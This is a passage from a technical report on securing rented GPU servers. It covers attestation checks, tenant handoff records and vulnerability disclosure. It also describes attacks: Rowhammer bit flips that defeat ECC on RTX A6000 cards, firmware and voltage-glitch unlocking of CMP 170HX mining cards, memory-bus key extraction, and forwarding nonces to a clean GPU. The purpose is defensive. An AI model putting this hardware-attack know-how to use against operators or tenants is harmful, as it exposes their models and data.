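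Regular checks between these events are also worthwhile, but repeating a startup measurement can't reveal a later change in memory. Bolted also monitored the server throughout the rental using IMA, the Linux feature described earlier. If IMA recorded a program or file outside the approved list, the tenant could revoke the server's keys, remove the server from the network and restart it.

A convenient time to check the server is when the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far. The tenant should keep at least one checkpoint from before the last clean check, because if the server then fails a check, any later checkpoint may already contain altered weights.

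### What happens with 1,024 GPUs

Checks that work well on one server can be frustrating on a large cluster. Suppose a job needs 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, all of them are healthy, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing the check falsely. If the failures are independent, the chance that every GPU passes is

0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.36

The job would start without a false alarm only about 36% of the time. With a false-failure rate of 0.01%, it would do so about 90% of the time. Both false-failure rates are illustrative.

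NVIDIA explains that NICo allocates whole servers, so one bad GPU holds back all eight in its server. The operator still doesn't need many spares. At the higher failure rate, four spare servers give a 99.6% chance that at least 128 of the 132 pass at the first attempt. At the lower rate, one spare gives a 99.5% chance that at least 128 of the 129 do.

If failures are random, retrying takes even fewer resources than keeping spares. One GPU in a million would falsely fail twice in a row, and all 1,024 would pass within two attempts 99.9% of the time. But many real failures aren't random. For example, rebooting never cleared the mismatch that lripoll96 reported. Neither retries nor spares help if a manifest's certificate expires, because every GPU with the version it covers fails at once.

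Retrying a failed check slightly weakens security. If a check catches a kind of tampering 99% of the time, and a server is accepted when it passes either of two attempts, the chance of missing that tampering rises from 1% to about 2%. The operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep the failed reports.

Staff also learn to ignore failures when there are many false alarms. If one GPU in 100,000 has been altered and the false-failure rate is 0.1%, about one failure in 100 is genuine. Someone under pressure to start an expensive job will be tempted to ignore the measurement that keeps failing, or to turn on automatic approval.

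Ignoring a failing measurement can produce the same pass rate as fixing the cause, but only the fix preserves the check. NVIDIA's driver update for Hopper GPUs with repaired memory is one such fix. If an exception is unavoidable, it should specify the exact measurement value, the affected versions and the cause, and it should expire. Accepting any value for that measurement would also allow a malicious change to pass.

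Even at the 0.01% rate, 30 daily checks of 1,024 GPUs would all pass only about 5% of the time. A single failure during a run should therefore lead to an immediate retry and, if that fails, a move to a spare server, without stopping the whole cluster to investigate.

### The record a tenant should receive

A tenant can judge a handoff only from a record of it. The operator should sign the record and leave out the previous tenant's name and data.

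| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Server and job | The server's permanent identifier and the job or rental it is for |
| Devices | The identity of the TPM and of every GPU, network card, DPU and switch in use |
| Baseline | The name and date of the approved bundle, with its firmware versions and settings |
| Cleaning | The result for each drive, host memory, GPU memory and the BMC's accounts and settings |
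| Verifier | Who ran it, on which machine, and which version of the rules it applied |
| Freshness | The nonce, who generated it, the time of each report and when the result expires |
| Evidence | The original signed reports and certificates, so the tenant can check them again |
| Results | Pass, fail or "not checked" for each component, and whether the evidence had a signature |
| Links | The NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet groups, and how the operator tested them |
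| Failures and retries | Every failed attempt since the last tenant left, and what fixed it |
| Exceptions | The reason, the approver, the end date and any override in force |
| Decision | Who or what admitted the server, and when |

"Not checked" is the most useful entry in the results, because without it a short list of passes can look complete. NICo keeps the timing, exit code and output of each validation test, but it limits how much output it stores and isn't meant for long-term logs, so the evidence needs separate storage.

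### What tenants can measure without special access

Some tenants get neither a record nor a signed report, especially those who rent consumer GPUs through an online marketplace. They can still measure the hardware's timing. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested this on five rented GPUs with a program that needs no administrator access.

A GPU contains many processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and some are closer than others to a given part of memory. The program runs on one SM at a time and measures how long each takes to read from different parts of memory. It then reduces the resulting map of delays to a short summary. A small certificate contains hashes of the summary, the program and its settings, and anyone can check the certificate without a GPU.

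The map is very stable. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, the typical delay varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The method also matched all 358 SMs from two GPUs to the correct GPU, but the two were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. A cloud tenant is more likely to need to distinguish one H100 from another. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for GPUs of the same model.

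The test recognises GPU types well. An H200's SMs fell into two groups of 66, with a 31-cycle delay for reaching the other group's memory. A B200's SMs formed two groups of 74, with a 30-cycle delay, and an older V100's SMs showed no division. A tenant paying for a B200 could therefore notice if the operator supplied a V100.

The certificate can also include a rough location. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply means the server is nearby. Measurements from 168 places put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. A simpler version with fewer measurements accepted Reykjavik as a possible location for a server in Sofia.

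None of this identifies the firmware, because the delays come mainly from the chip's physical layout and someone could alter the VBIOS without changing them. Alpay and Alpay state that the certificate doesn't prove firmware integrity. Its hashes reveal later edits, but they aren't a signature from the GPU, so a dishonest operator who controlled the host's software might supply saved measurements.

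A new tenant also has no earlier map of the GPU to compare with. The method is most useful after the handoff. A tenant who measured the GPU on the first day can measure it again later and look for signs that the operator has moved the job to different hardware.

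## Why a server can pass and still be unsafe

A passing attestation report means that a device with a certain key measured certain firmware at a certain time, and that the measurements match the reference values. A server can meet all these conditions and still be unsafe to use. The table groups the reasons by cause because each cause needs a different response.

| Cause | What the report still proves | What would reveal the problem | What helps |
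|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine firmware has a flaw | Which release the device has | A security bulletin for that release | A minimum version; less access for tenants |
| Something changed after the measurement | The state at the time of the measurement | Memory error counts; monitoring during the rental | Memory protections; a full power-off between tenants |
| Nobody measured the part | The state of the other parts | Comparing the report with the full list of parts and settings | Reading settings back; testing links; reflashing |
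| Someone has broken the root of trust or stolen its keys | Possibly nothing | Physical inspection; a public disclosure of the attack | Physical security; revoking keys; replacing hardware |
| The report came from another device | That a healthy device exists somewhere | An identifier that differs from the operator's record | Recording identities on arrival |
| The vendor signed or published something wrong | That the device matches what the vendor published | Outside review; rebuilding the firmware from source | Open firmware; independent reference values |

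### Genuine firmware with a flaw

A genuine firmware release with a security flaw still matches its manifest. Mondoo's *CVE-2024-0141* describes such a flaw in the VBIOS of eight-GPU Hopper boards. A tenant with access to a GPU could write to a register that should have been off limits and put the GPU into a bad state, which might stop it from working.

Newer systems have had similar problems. stack.watch's *NVIDIA B300 MCU CX8 Exploit* (2026) describes a flaw in a B300 microcontroller that could allow data tampering and denial of service. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) classes it as a debug mode that can override locks, rates it low severity and lists a patch. The rating is low partly because an attacker needs high privileges, which is less reassuring in a bare-metal rental, where the tenant is the host's administrator.

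When a server passes from one tenant to another, the worst flaws are those that let a tenant write to flash. According to Intruder's *CVE-2022-42285*, a flaw in the UEFI firmware of NVIDIA's DGX A100 let a privileged user turn off the flash chip's protection. An operator who relied on that protection to block firmware writes during a rental would have thought the server was safer than it was.

Attestation still helps with this kind of problem. Once a vendor announces a flaw, the operator can use stored reports to find which servers had the affected release and during which rentals, then check those servers more thoroughly instead of suspecting the whole fleet.

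### Memory changes after the check

Eclypsium's October 2026 demonstration altered a model in the host's memory after the normal checks had finished. A tenant may also be able to alter memory from an ordinary GPU program, without first compromising a BMC or DPU.

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of tightly packed cells. Reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can use this to change data it has no permission to write. The attack doesn't alter any firmware or setting, so a new attestation report would look the same as one from before the attack.

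*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), the University of Toronto work mentioned earlier, demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory, on an RTX A6000. On a GPU that users shared by taking turns, one user could ruin the accuracy of another's model by flipping a single bit.

In 2026, three more attacks went beyond damaging data and took control of the host by changing the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the IOMMU off, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the GPU driver, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

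These attacks produced only 16 to 758 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models by concentrating the reads on the rows next to the target.

| Attack | Cards | Protections during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Error correction off | Damage to another user's model |
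| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | Error correction and IOMMU off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | Error correction off, IOMMU on | Control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Error correction off, IOMMU on | Control of the host in about a minute |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | Error correction on; IOMMU on for one method and off for another | Control of the host after about four days' preparation |

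GPUThor needs no administrator rights, only permission to run a program on the GPU. A tenant in a shared container normally has that permission.

Lin and colleagues also found that, with error correction off, taking over the host of an A6000 took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. Nearly all the difference came from the search for a bit flip in a useful place, which took about 20 seconds instead of 20.4 hours. An operator might notice a program that behaves oddly for most of a day but has little chance of stopping one that needs about a minute.

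### What error correction can and can't do

Error correction (ECC) stores extra bits that let the GPU detect and repair flipped bits. Lin and colleagues inferred from the GPU's behaviour that an A6000 stores one byte of check data for every 16 bytes. The GPU can repair one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes. If two flip, it can detect the error but can't repair it, and on these cards all running programs stop until someone resets the GPU. Three flipped bits can look like a single flipped bit somewhere else, in which case the GPU flips a fourth bit that was correct and keeps running.

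For a year, ECC was a sufficient defense against Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's July 2025 notice that ECC had stopped GPUHammer. GPUThor defeats ECC by producing so many bit flips that two or three sometimes fall in the same ECC-protected group.

On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers recorded 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one three-bit error that it missed. The missed error gave them control of the host even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also exploitable because the GPU kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error. That method required the IOMMU to be off and assumed the attacker already knew a certain memory address.

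The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers took over the host on all four GPU models with ECC on. The paper shows this only for the A6000. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that had ECC off and didn't let customers turn it on.

Every baseline should therefore include ECC, and the provider's setting shows why an operator or tenant should check it. With ECC on, an attacker can no longer use the one-minute attack and needs one that takes days to prepare and risks crashing the GPU. On the A6000, hammering caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. But "ECC on" in a handoff record does not prove that nobody can alter the GPU's memory.

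There is no patch for GPUThor. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA's August 2026 notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error counts, and restricting untrusted programs. The researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between tenants who don't trust each other. Strong protection probably requires new memory hardware, such as error correction that can handle several flipped bits at once.

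### Workstation and data-centre cards

All four vulnerable models are Ampere-generation workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, which is in separate chips around the GPU. Large training servers use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked inside the GPU's package. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the one HBM card they tested, an A30, or on several other GDDR cards, including the A10, L4 and L40. NVIDIA also says the same patterns produced no flips in HBM2e, the memory in the 80 GB A100.

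The A30 uses the same GA100 chip as the A100, so its result is some reassurance for A100 owners. But a test of one card can't show that every batch of memory is safe, and the tests didn't include an H100 or B200. The researchers warn that the A100's ECC is of a similar strength, so a three-bit error there could also go unnoticed, though nobody in this line of work has produced one on an A100.

Operators that rent out A4000 to A6000 cards should treat Rowhammer as a current threat and avoid sharing those cards between customers. Operators with HBM cards can reasonably treat it as a risk to watch.

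### Memory attacks and the next tenant

Flipped bits disappear when the operator cuts the power, so the next tenant doesn't inherit them. Changes made by someone who controls the host can last much longer. A container tenant who takes over the host gains the powers of a bare-metal tenant and could alter firmware. If the operator suspects such an attack, it should clean and check the server as it would after a bare-metal rental, even if the tenant rented only a container.

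With ECC on, an attack usually leaves traces. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, and after an unrepairable error it permanently replaces the affected row of memory with a spare. Each section of memory, called a bank, has eight spare rows. Hammering an A6000 used up one bank's spares within 18 hours, and the next error set a flag that marks the GPU as defective. The operator should therefore record the error counts, replaced rows and this flag before and after every tenancy.

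A low count doesn't rule out an attack. Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that a missed three-bit error doesn't cause a row replacement. They also avoided row replacements on their own card by rewriting part of its flash before a reset. A bare-metal tenant might do the same to hide the evidence. An operator that controls the host, as with containers, can avoid some of these problems by collecting the counts throughout the rental and storing them on another machine.

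### Parts the report leaves out

Some unsafe servers pass because the problem is in a part that no measurement covers. Earlier examples include a modified GPU driver on the host and the routes between GPUs in a shared server. The firmware in drives and power supplies can also go unmeasured.

A GPU must be in a "ready" state before it accepts work. In its H100 tests, CENSUS found that NVIDIA doesn't define this state technically and that the signed attestation report doesn't include it, so a tenant can't use the report to confirm that the GPU is ready (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025).

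A measurement can also be present but contain no useful information. In the same tests, some of the registers that Intel's processor reserves for measuring the boot process stayed at zero, which was normal because the software image didn't use the boot stages they record. A rule requiring those registers to be zero would pass without checking any code, and it could make a list of matching values look more thorough than it is.

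The operator can find these gaps by comparing the signed measurements with the baseline line by line. Any part or setting without a meaningful measurement needs another kind of check, or reflashing.

### FACEB13D and the mining card

The previous problems leave the attestation system intact. The failure is more serious when an attacker controls the code or keys that the system relies on, because the attacker may then be able to put anything in a report.

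Some of the best evidence about this risk comes from people trying to improve the CMP 170HX, a cheap graphics card that NVIDIA released in 2021 for cryptocurrency mining. It contains the same GA100 chip as the A100, but NVIDIA restricted its speed and made only 8 or 10 GB of its memory available. Owners have a strong incentive to remove these limits and complete control of the card while they try.

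Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a computer security event in Darmstadt in September, explained how a group used software to unlock 64 GB of memory and the card's full computing power. NVIDIA ships each piece of the chip's firmware in two encrypted versions, one for production and one for testing. The group guessed the test key, which let them read the code. They then found and exploited a flaw in the program that loads other firmware.

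The loader had a genuine NVIDIA signature, so the attackers didn't have to forge one. The card checked the signature and ran the loader. A flaw in the loader then let the attackers take control of it. Encryption had made the flaw harder to find but hadn't removed it.

Another researcher, Jon Pry of Arizona State University, had published a related attack in June. According to KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026), the attack also used NVIDIA's signed boot code and did not require the signing keys or opening the card. Pry gained the highest privilege level on one of the chip's security controllers, then changed the settings that override its fuses.

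Those changes survived a GPU reset and a driver reinstallation because they were in a part of the chip that stays powered during a reset. Disconnecting the power should clear them, although KOCPC doesn't describe testing this. An operator who only restarts a server between tenants could miss such a change, which is another reason to power the server off fully.

Neither account demonstrates an attack on a production A100, so it would be wrong to tell a customer that FACEB13D has compromised the A100. Krohn and colleagues used an A100 engineering sample to compare firmware versions and work out where the mining card's limits came from. However, the A100 has the same chip as the mining card and similar firmware, so a similar flaw is plausible, and the lack of a demonstrated attack doesn't show that the A100's firmware protection is sound.

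The larger concern is the newer GPUs that can attest. KOCPC reports Pry's argument that confidential computing on the H100 and Blackwell relies on the same kind of highly privileged firmware. If that firmware had a similar flaw, a malicious host might be able to break through the isolation. The argument doesn't show that these GPUs have the flaw, but buyers have good reason to ask NVIDIA which security controllers share code with the GA100 and whether anyone outside the company has reviewed that code.

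### Changing the fuses

In November, Kate (2026) showed in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that someone with physical access to a GA100 card can blow fuses of their choice by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply at the right moment. Fuses are supposed to be tamper-proof after manufacture. Kate reported the flaw to NVIDIA before publishing it, and another researcher had found it independently.

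Blowing a fuse is practically irreversible, so it should only add restrictions to a chip, but on the GA100, blowing certain fuses removes them. Kate used this to give an 8 GB mining card 80 GB of memory and the fast NVLink connection that NVIDIA had disabled. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that other owners have repeated the result with a small hobbyist computer, and contrasts this permanent change with a reversible software patch that unlocks 64 GB.

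A remote tenant can't modify a card this way to attack the next customer. The risk comes from technicians, repair shops and sellers of used cards. Someone could also sell a modified mining card as an A100. A simple speed test wouldn't expose it, since Kate's card was 18% faster than a retail A100 in one test. But its device name appeared only as "NVIDIA Graphics Device", and it had 124 active processors instead of the 108 in a retail A100. An operator that checks the device identifier and the number of processors on arrival would notice both differences.

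If a fuse is wrong, cleaning won't fix it. The operator has to replace the card.

### Physical attacks on processor attestation

Confidential virtual machines also depend on the host processor, and researchers have extracted signing keys from processors. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack in which they inserted a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

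The processors in the tests produced the same ciphertext whenever they encrypted the same data at the same address. Repeated patterns in the traffic revealed information about the data, which the researchers used to recover secret keys. These included keys that Intel's attestation depends on, taken from a machine that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. Two related attacks that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory.

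An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report that describes a protected virtual machine when the real one has no protection. The signature is valid, and the measurements match what the verifier expects. Repeating the check with a new nonce doesn't help, because the attacker can sign that too.

TEE.fail didn't extract a key from a GPU, but it still affects GPU attestation because an NVIDIA GPU's report isn't tied to a particular processor's report. An attacker can therefore present a forged processor report with a genuine GPU report, and the tenant may send its model to a machine whose owner can read it. The GPU's own memory is harder to tap because HBM is inside the package, with no accessible connector for a listening device.

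Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA excludes them too. This position is reasonable if the tenant trusts the data centre operator and mainly fears other customers. It is much less satisfactory for a tenant who bought confidential computing as protection from the operator, because the operator has physical access to the servers.

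Attackers don't always need physical access. Researchers have shown that on AMD processors, a malicious operator could interfere with the setup of a table that protects virtual machines' memory. The operator could then forge attestation and run a supposedly protected virtual machine in debug mode.

The practical defence against physical attacks is ordinary building security. A tenant with a very valuable model should ask who can open the racks, whether two people have to be present, how the operator records visits, and what happens to a server that leaves the building for repair. An auditor has to visit the site to get the answers, because no attestation report contains them.

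### A genuine report from another device

An attacker with access to a healthy GPU may not need to steal a key. Suppose a dishonest operator owns one clean H100 and ten servers with altered GPUs. The operator could forward every tenant's nonce to the clean GPU and return the signed report. Each report would be fresh and genuine, but it would describe the clean GPU instead of the one assigned to the tenant.

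An operator can catch a substituted report by checking it against the identifiers it recorded when the device arrived. A tenant usually has no such record, so it needs evidence that the device that produced the report is the one that will receive its data.

CENSUS built a check that does part of this for an H100 in a confidential virtual machine:

1. The tenant sends a nonce to the virtual machine.
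2. Software in the virtual machine creates a new certificate for encrypted connections. It puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the processor's signed report.
3. The tenant checks the report, then connects to the virtual machine and confirms that the connection uses that certificate.
4. The virtual machine checks its GPU and returns NVIDIA's signed result over the same connection.
5. If the result is good, the tenant uploads its work, again over the same connection.

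The hash in the second step prevents a simple substitution. Another machine can forward the processor's report, but it can't complete the encrypted connection without the certificate's private key, which stays in the virtual machine.

The link to the GPU is weaker because it depends on software in the virtual machine, which chooses the GPU's nonce and requests its report. The tenant relies on the processor's report to show that this software can be trusted. An attacker who has stolen the processor's signing key, as in TEE.fail, can run malicious software that fetches a report from a GPU elsewhere.

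In April 2025, CENSUS joined the two checks by hand because Intel's combined check didn't work on Google Cloud. A combined check saves work and prevents mistakes, but it can't create a link that the hardware doesn't provide. The tenant still has to check that the processor, the GPUs and the encrypted connection all belong to the same machine.

### When the vendor is wrong

Every check against a vendor's reference values depends on the vendor having signed the right firmware and published the right values. NVIDIA's memory repairs on some Hopper GPUs caused healthy devices to fail the check, which was inconvenient but visible. An error that let unsafe devices pass would be harder to notice, because operators have little reason to investigate a device that passes.

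CENSUS criticised firmware that customers can't verify and signing arrangements that concentrate trust in the vendors. It could check Intel's program for signing reports from confidential virtual machines because Intel publishes the source code and build instructions. CENSUS compiled the program and got the same measurement as Intel's signed version, which confirmed that the signed version came from the published code.

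It couldn't do this for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines. At the time, Intel provided no way to rebuild the module and compare the result. The field that should identify the module's signer was also empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel was the signer. A tenant could see that the module had the expected measurement but couldn't tell what code that measurement represented.

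NVIDIA's GPUs present a similar problem, because an outsider can't compile the H100's firmware to reproduce the hashes in its manifest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the 2026 revision of the study by Gu and colleagues, describes NVIDIA's confidential computing system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

CENSUS also warned that Intel has the technical ability to certify new attestation keys for a processor. CENSUS advised tenants to check the measurements themselves instead of accepting the verdict of Intel's service. That would catch a wrong verdict, but not a report forged with a newly certified key, because a forger would include the correct measurements.

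The most direct way to reduce this dependence on vendors is to use open firmware. Bolted, the tenant-controlled design from 2019, used LinuxBoot so that tenants could compile the firmware themselves. OpenBMC offers something similar for management controllers. Open code has not necessarily been examined, but a tenant with enough at stake can pay someone to examine it.

A vendor that won't publish its code can let an outside laboratory examine it in private. Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, an approved reviewer inspects a device's firmware and publishes a short signed report with the hash of the version it reviewed. An operator can compare that hash with its baseline to check whether the review covers the firmware it uses. Each review covers only one release, so the next update may need another.

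The root of trust can be open too. Caliptra, a project founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, publishes the circuit design and firmware for this part of the chip, which stores the chip's identity, measures its first firmware and signs reports. Outsiders can look for flaws like the one FACEB13D exploited before manufacturers build the design into millions of chips.

Even with an open design, tenants must still trust the manufacturer to build the chip as published and to protect its signing keys. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but a particular NVIDIA GPU may not contain it. A buyer should ask which root of trust each device has, which version it is, and whether the vendor has changed it.

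For most operators, outside review is the most realistic improvement in the short term. They can require it when they buy hardware, and vendors don't have to give up trade secrets. Open roots of trust offer more in the long run, because several reviewers can check the same foundation and competing products can share the fixes.

### Keys that are hard to replace

Attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs and Intel's processors also depends on the elliptic-curve signatures on their reports. These signatures are secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do. Post-quantum signatures use different mathematics that should resist such an attack.

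On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They didn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the findings affect attestation. Operators should follow the details as they emerge and find out now which algorithms their devices use. One device can depend on several. The GA100's firmware, for example, has RSA signatures, which are based on a different mathematical problem from elliptic curves.

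If one of these algorithms did fail, some parts of the attestation system would be much easier to repair than others.

| Signature | Where the key or algorithm is | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| On a vendor's manifest | The vendor's own systems and the verifier's software | The vendor signs the manifest again, and operators update the verifier |
| On a verification result | The verification service | The service changes its key and algorithm |
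| On a device's report | The device's firmware, with a key that the vendor certified | New firmware and a new certificate, if the hardware allows it; otherwise a new device |
| On the first firmware a device loads | Fixed code and fuses in the chip | Usually a new chip |

The last row is the most difficult. The code that checks a chip's first firmware is made permanent to stop attackers from changing it, so the vendor can't change it either. If the chip recognises only one kind of signature and someone learns to forge it, they could sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept. Designing, making and installing replacement chips takes years, and a large fleet contains many kinds of device.

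A firmware update could let a device sign its reports with a new post-quantum key derived from the secret in its fuses, but someone has to vouch for the new key. If the device's old key signs the new one, that endorsement is trustworthy only if it was made before anyone could forge the old key's signatures. Vendors that intend to make this change should therefore do it early, and operators should keep dated copies of the device certificates they collect now.

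Support for post-quantum signatures is still limited. SPDM 1.4 added them to the standard in 2025, but NVIDIA's documentation from that year lists SPDM 1.1 for its network devices. Caliptra 2.0 includes circuits for ML-DSA, a US standard for post-quantum signatures, so chips that use this version can support them from the start. Since 2022, Infineon has sold a TPM that checks its own firmware updates with post-quantum signatures but still signs its reports with conventional keys.

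The Infineon example shows that "post-quantum ready" on a data sheet is too vague. A buyer needs to know whether each of three signatures is post-quantum: those on the first firmware, on updates and on attestation reports. The signature on the first firmware matters most for hardware that will be in service into the 2030s, because the operator probably won't be able to change it later.

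## Reporting vulnerabilities and updating the fleet

Some hardware flaws can't be fixed with an update, but makers can correct most flaws in firmware and drivers by releasing a new version. The operator then has to install it on every affected server, including those in the middle of a month-long training run, and stop accepting the old version.

### From a private report to a new baseline

A flaw normally goes through seven stages.

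1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, so that attackers don't learn about it before a fix exists.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw, works out which products have it, and agrees a publication date with the finder.
3. The maker or another authorised body gives the flaw a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
4. The maker releases a fixed version and a security bulletin that lists the affected products.
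5. The maker publishes reference values for the fixed version. The operator tests it with the rest of the firmware bundle and adds the new bundle to the baseline.
6. The operator installs the new bundle across the fleet.
7. The operator's verifier stops accepting the old bundle.

A fixed version can come out before its reference values. If the operator installs it then, every updated server will fail attestation, so the operator should first confirm that the manifest containing those values exists.

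The operator needs its own record of which flaws, identified by CVE number, affect each release, because an attestation report identifies only the release. One bulletin can cover many flaws. NVIDIA's list of security bulletins includes a critical entry from 11 January 2024 that covers DGX H100 and A100 systems and has 11 CVE numbers. An entry for the BMC on BlueField DPUs followed 11 days later. An operator with both products had two updates to test within two weeks and good reason to test them together.

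BMC fixes often take longer because they pass through another company. AMI, for example, sells its MegaRAC firmware to server makers, which adapt it to their own boards. The fix for CVE-2024-54085, the first BMC flaw on the US list of exploited vulnerabilities, is an example of this delay.

| Date | What happened | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2025 | Eclypsium found the flaw and reported it to AMI | Nothing, unless someone gave it private notice |
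| 11 March 2025 | AMI published an advisory and a fix for server makers | Find its MegaRAC servers and restrict access to their BMCs |
| 18 March 2025 | Eclypsium published its findings | Ask each server maker for a release date |
| April 2025 | ASUS released fixed firmware for several boards | Test and install it on those boards |
| 25 June 2025 | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw as exploited | Treat every remaining server as urgent |
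| 16 July 2025 | CISA's deadline for US federal civilian agencies passed | Replace or isolate anything still without a fix |

CISA's listing came 106 days after AMI's advisory. An operator whose server maker took three months to adapt the fix had only about two weeks of that time left to install it. Until the fix arrived, the operator's best protection was a management network that tenants and outsiders couldn't reach.

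Anyone can read a fix to OpenBMC, the open-source BMC firmware, as soon as the project adds it to the public code, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. OpenBMC's security response team therefore takes reports privately and gives server makers a chance to prepare. An operator that builds its own OpenBMC firmware can install the fix without waiting for a server maker, but it then has to test the firmware and compute the new reference values itself.

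### Reporting an unexplained measurement

An operator may be the first to see signs of a new flaw or attack. Most failed measurements have ordinary causes, such as an incomplete reset, a memory repair or a half-finished update. If a measurement still doesn't match after those are ruled out, the operator should report it privately to the component's maker, and to the server's maker if that company customised the firmware.

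| What to send | Why the maker needs it |
|---|---|
| The device's model, serial number and certificates | To confirm that the device is genuine and look up its repair history |
| The original signed report and the nonce | To check the signature and read every measurement |
| The verifier's result, its version and the manifests it used | To rule out a fault in the verifier |
| Versions of all firmware and drivers on the server | To reproduce the same combination |
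| Logs from the BMC, the host's startup and the GPU driver | To see updates, resets and errors before the failure |
| The times of the last pass and the first failure | To narrow down when the change happened |
| A report from a healthy device of the same model | To show which measurements differ |
| A list of what the operator has already tried | To avoid mistaking a repair attempt for the original fault |

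The H100 mismatch at index 9 was harder to diagnose because the customer's public post left out the GPU identifiers.

An operator can post publicly about a fault that looks like a software bug. If the fault might be due to tampering, the operator should use the maker's private channel and encrypt the report, because the logs can contain network addresses and customer names.

### Keeping evidence before reflashing

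Reflashing removes the altered firmware and the best evidence of what the tenant or intruder did. The operator should collect evidence before reflashing, starting with the most fragile.

1. Disconnect the server from tenant and management networks, but leave it on. Stop any automatic cleanup.
2. Request new signed reports from every component that can produce them, before any reset.
3. Copy the BMC's logs, accounts and settings, the TPM's event log, and the driver's logs. If malware may be running, copy the host's memory too.
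4. Turn the server off and copy its drives.
5. Read the flash chips with an external device, including the backup copies of the firmware.
6. Compute a hash of every copy, store the copies on another system, and record who handled them.

The first step is easy to miss with NICo because it begins cleaning a server in the background after a tenant releases it. If attestation is on and fails, NICo stops before erasing the drives, which helps preserve the evidence. If attestation is off, NICo may erase the drives before anyone suspects a problem.

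Copies of memory and drives can contain the previous tenant's model or personal data. The contract should say when the operator may make such copies, who may read them and how long the operator may keep them.

It is sensible to keep at least one affected board unchanged until the maker has examined it. Holding back an eight-GPU server is expensive, but mishandling evidence can cost more. South Korean authorities are investigating whether the telecoms company LG Uplus deliberately destroyed evidence by reinstalling operating systems or scrapping servers during a breach inquiry, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[종합] PHP 취약점부터 5G·AIDC까지⋯과방위, ICT 현안 집중 점검*. LG Uplus's chief executive told parliament in October that the company would take responsibility if investigators confirmed the allegations. An operator that reinstalls a server for routine reasons could face the same suspicion if it has no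 copy of what was on the server and no record of why it was reinstalled.

### Who should hear first

GPU makers sometimes tell large cloud companies about a flaw before telling the public. The argument for this is strong when one company's servers hold the work of thousands of customers. A large cloud company can also test a fix on more combinations of hardware than the maker has, and it needs time to restart its servers in stages.

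The Xen Project, which develops an open-source hypervisor, has a formal system for telling listed organisations about vulnerabilities before the public, typically about two weeks ahead. In September 2014, Amazon used one such period to restart up to a tenth of its virtual server fleet before Xen disclosed a serious flaw.

The argument against giving the largest companies early notice is that it leaves everyone else exposed and gives those companies a commercial advantage. Researchers told Intel about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws in 2017, and the largest cloud companies spent months preparing. The flaws became public in January 2018, a few days before the planned date, and many smaller clouds had made no preparations. A specialist GPU cloud could easily be in the same position today, even though its bare-metal customers have deeper access than most customers of a large cloud.

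Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Even without a leak, attackers who see a sudden wave of restarts at a large cloud can infer that something is wrong.

Secrecy is also becoming less useful. AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found the same 18-year-old UEFI flaw, so a maker can't assume attackers won't find a flaw that a researcher has found. This favours a short period of early notice over a long one, and an early-notice list that any operator can join by meeting published conditions, such as renting servers to outside customers and having a team to handle private reports. An operator should ask each supplier whether it has such a list before needing one.

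### The NHN Cloud breach

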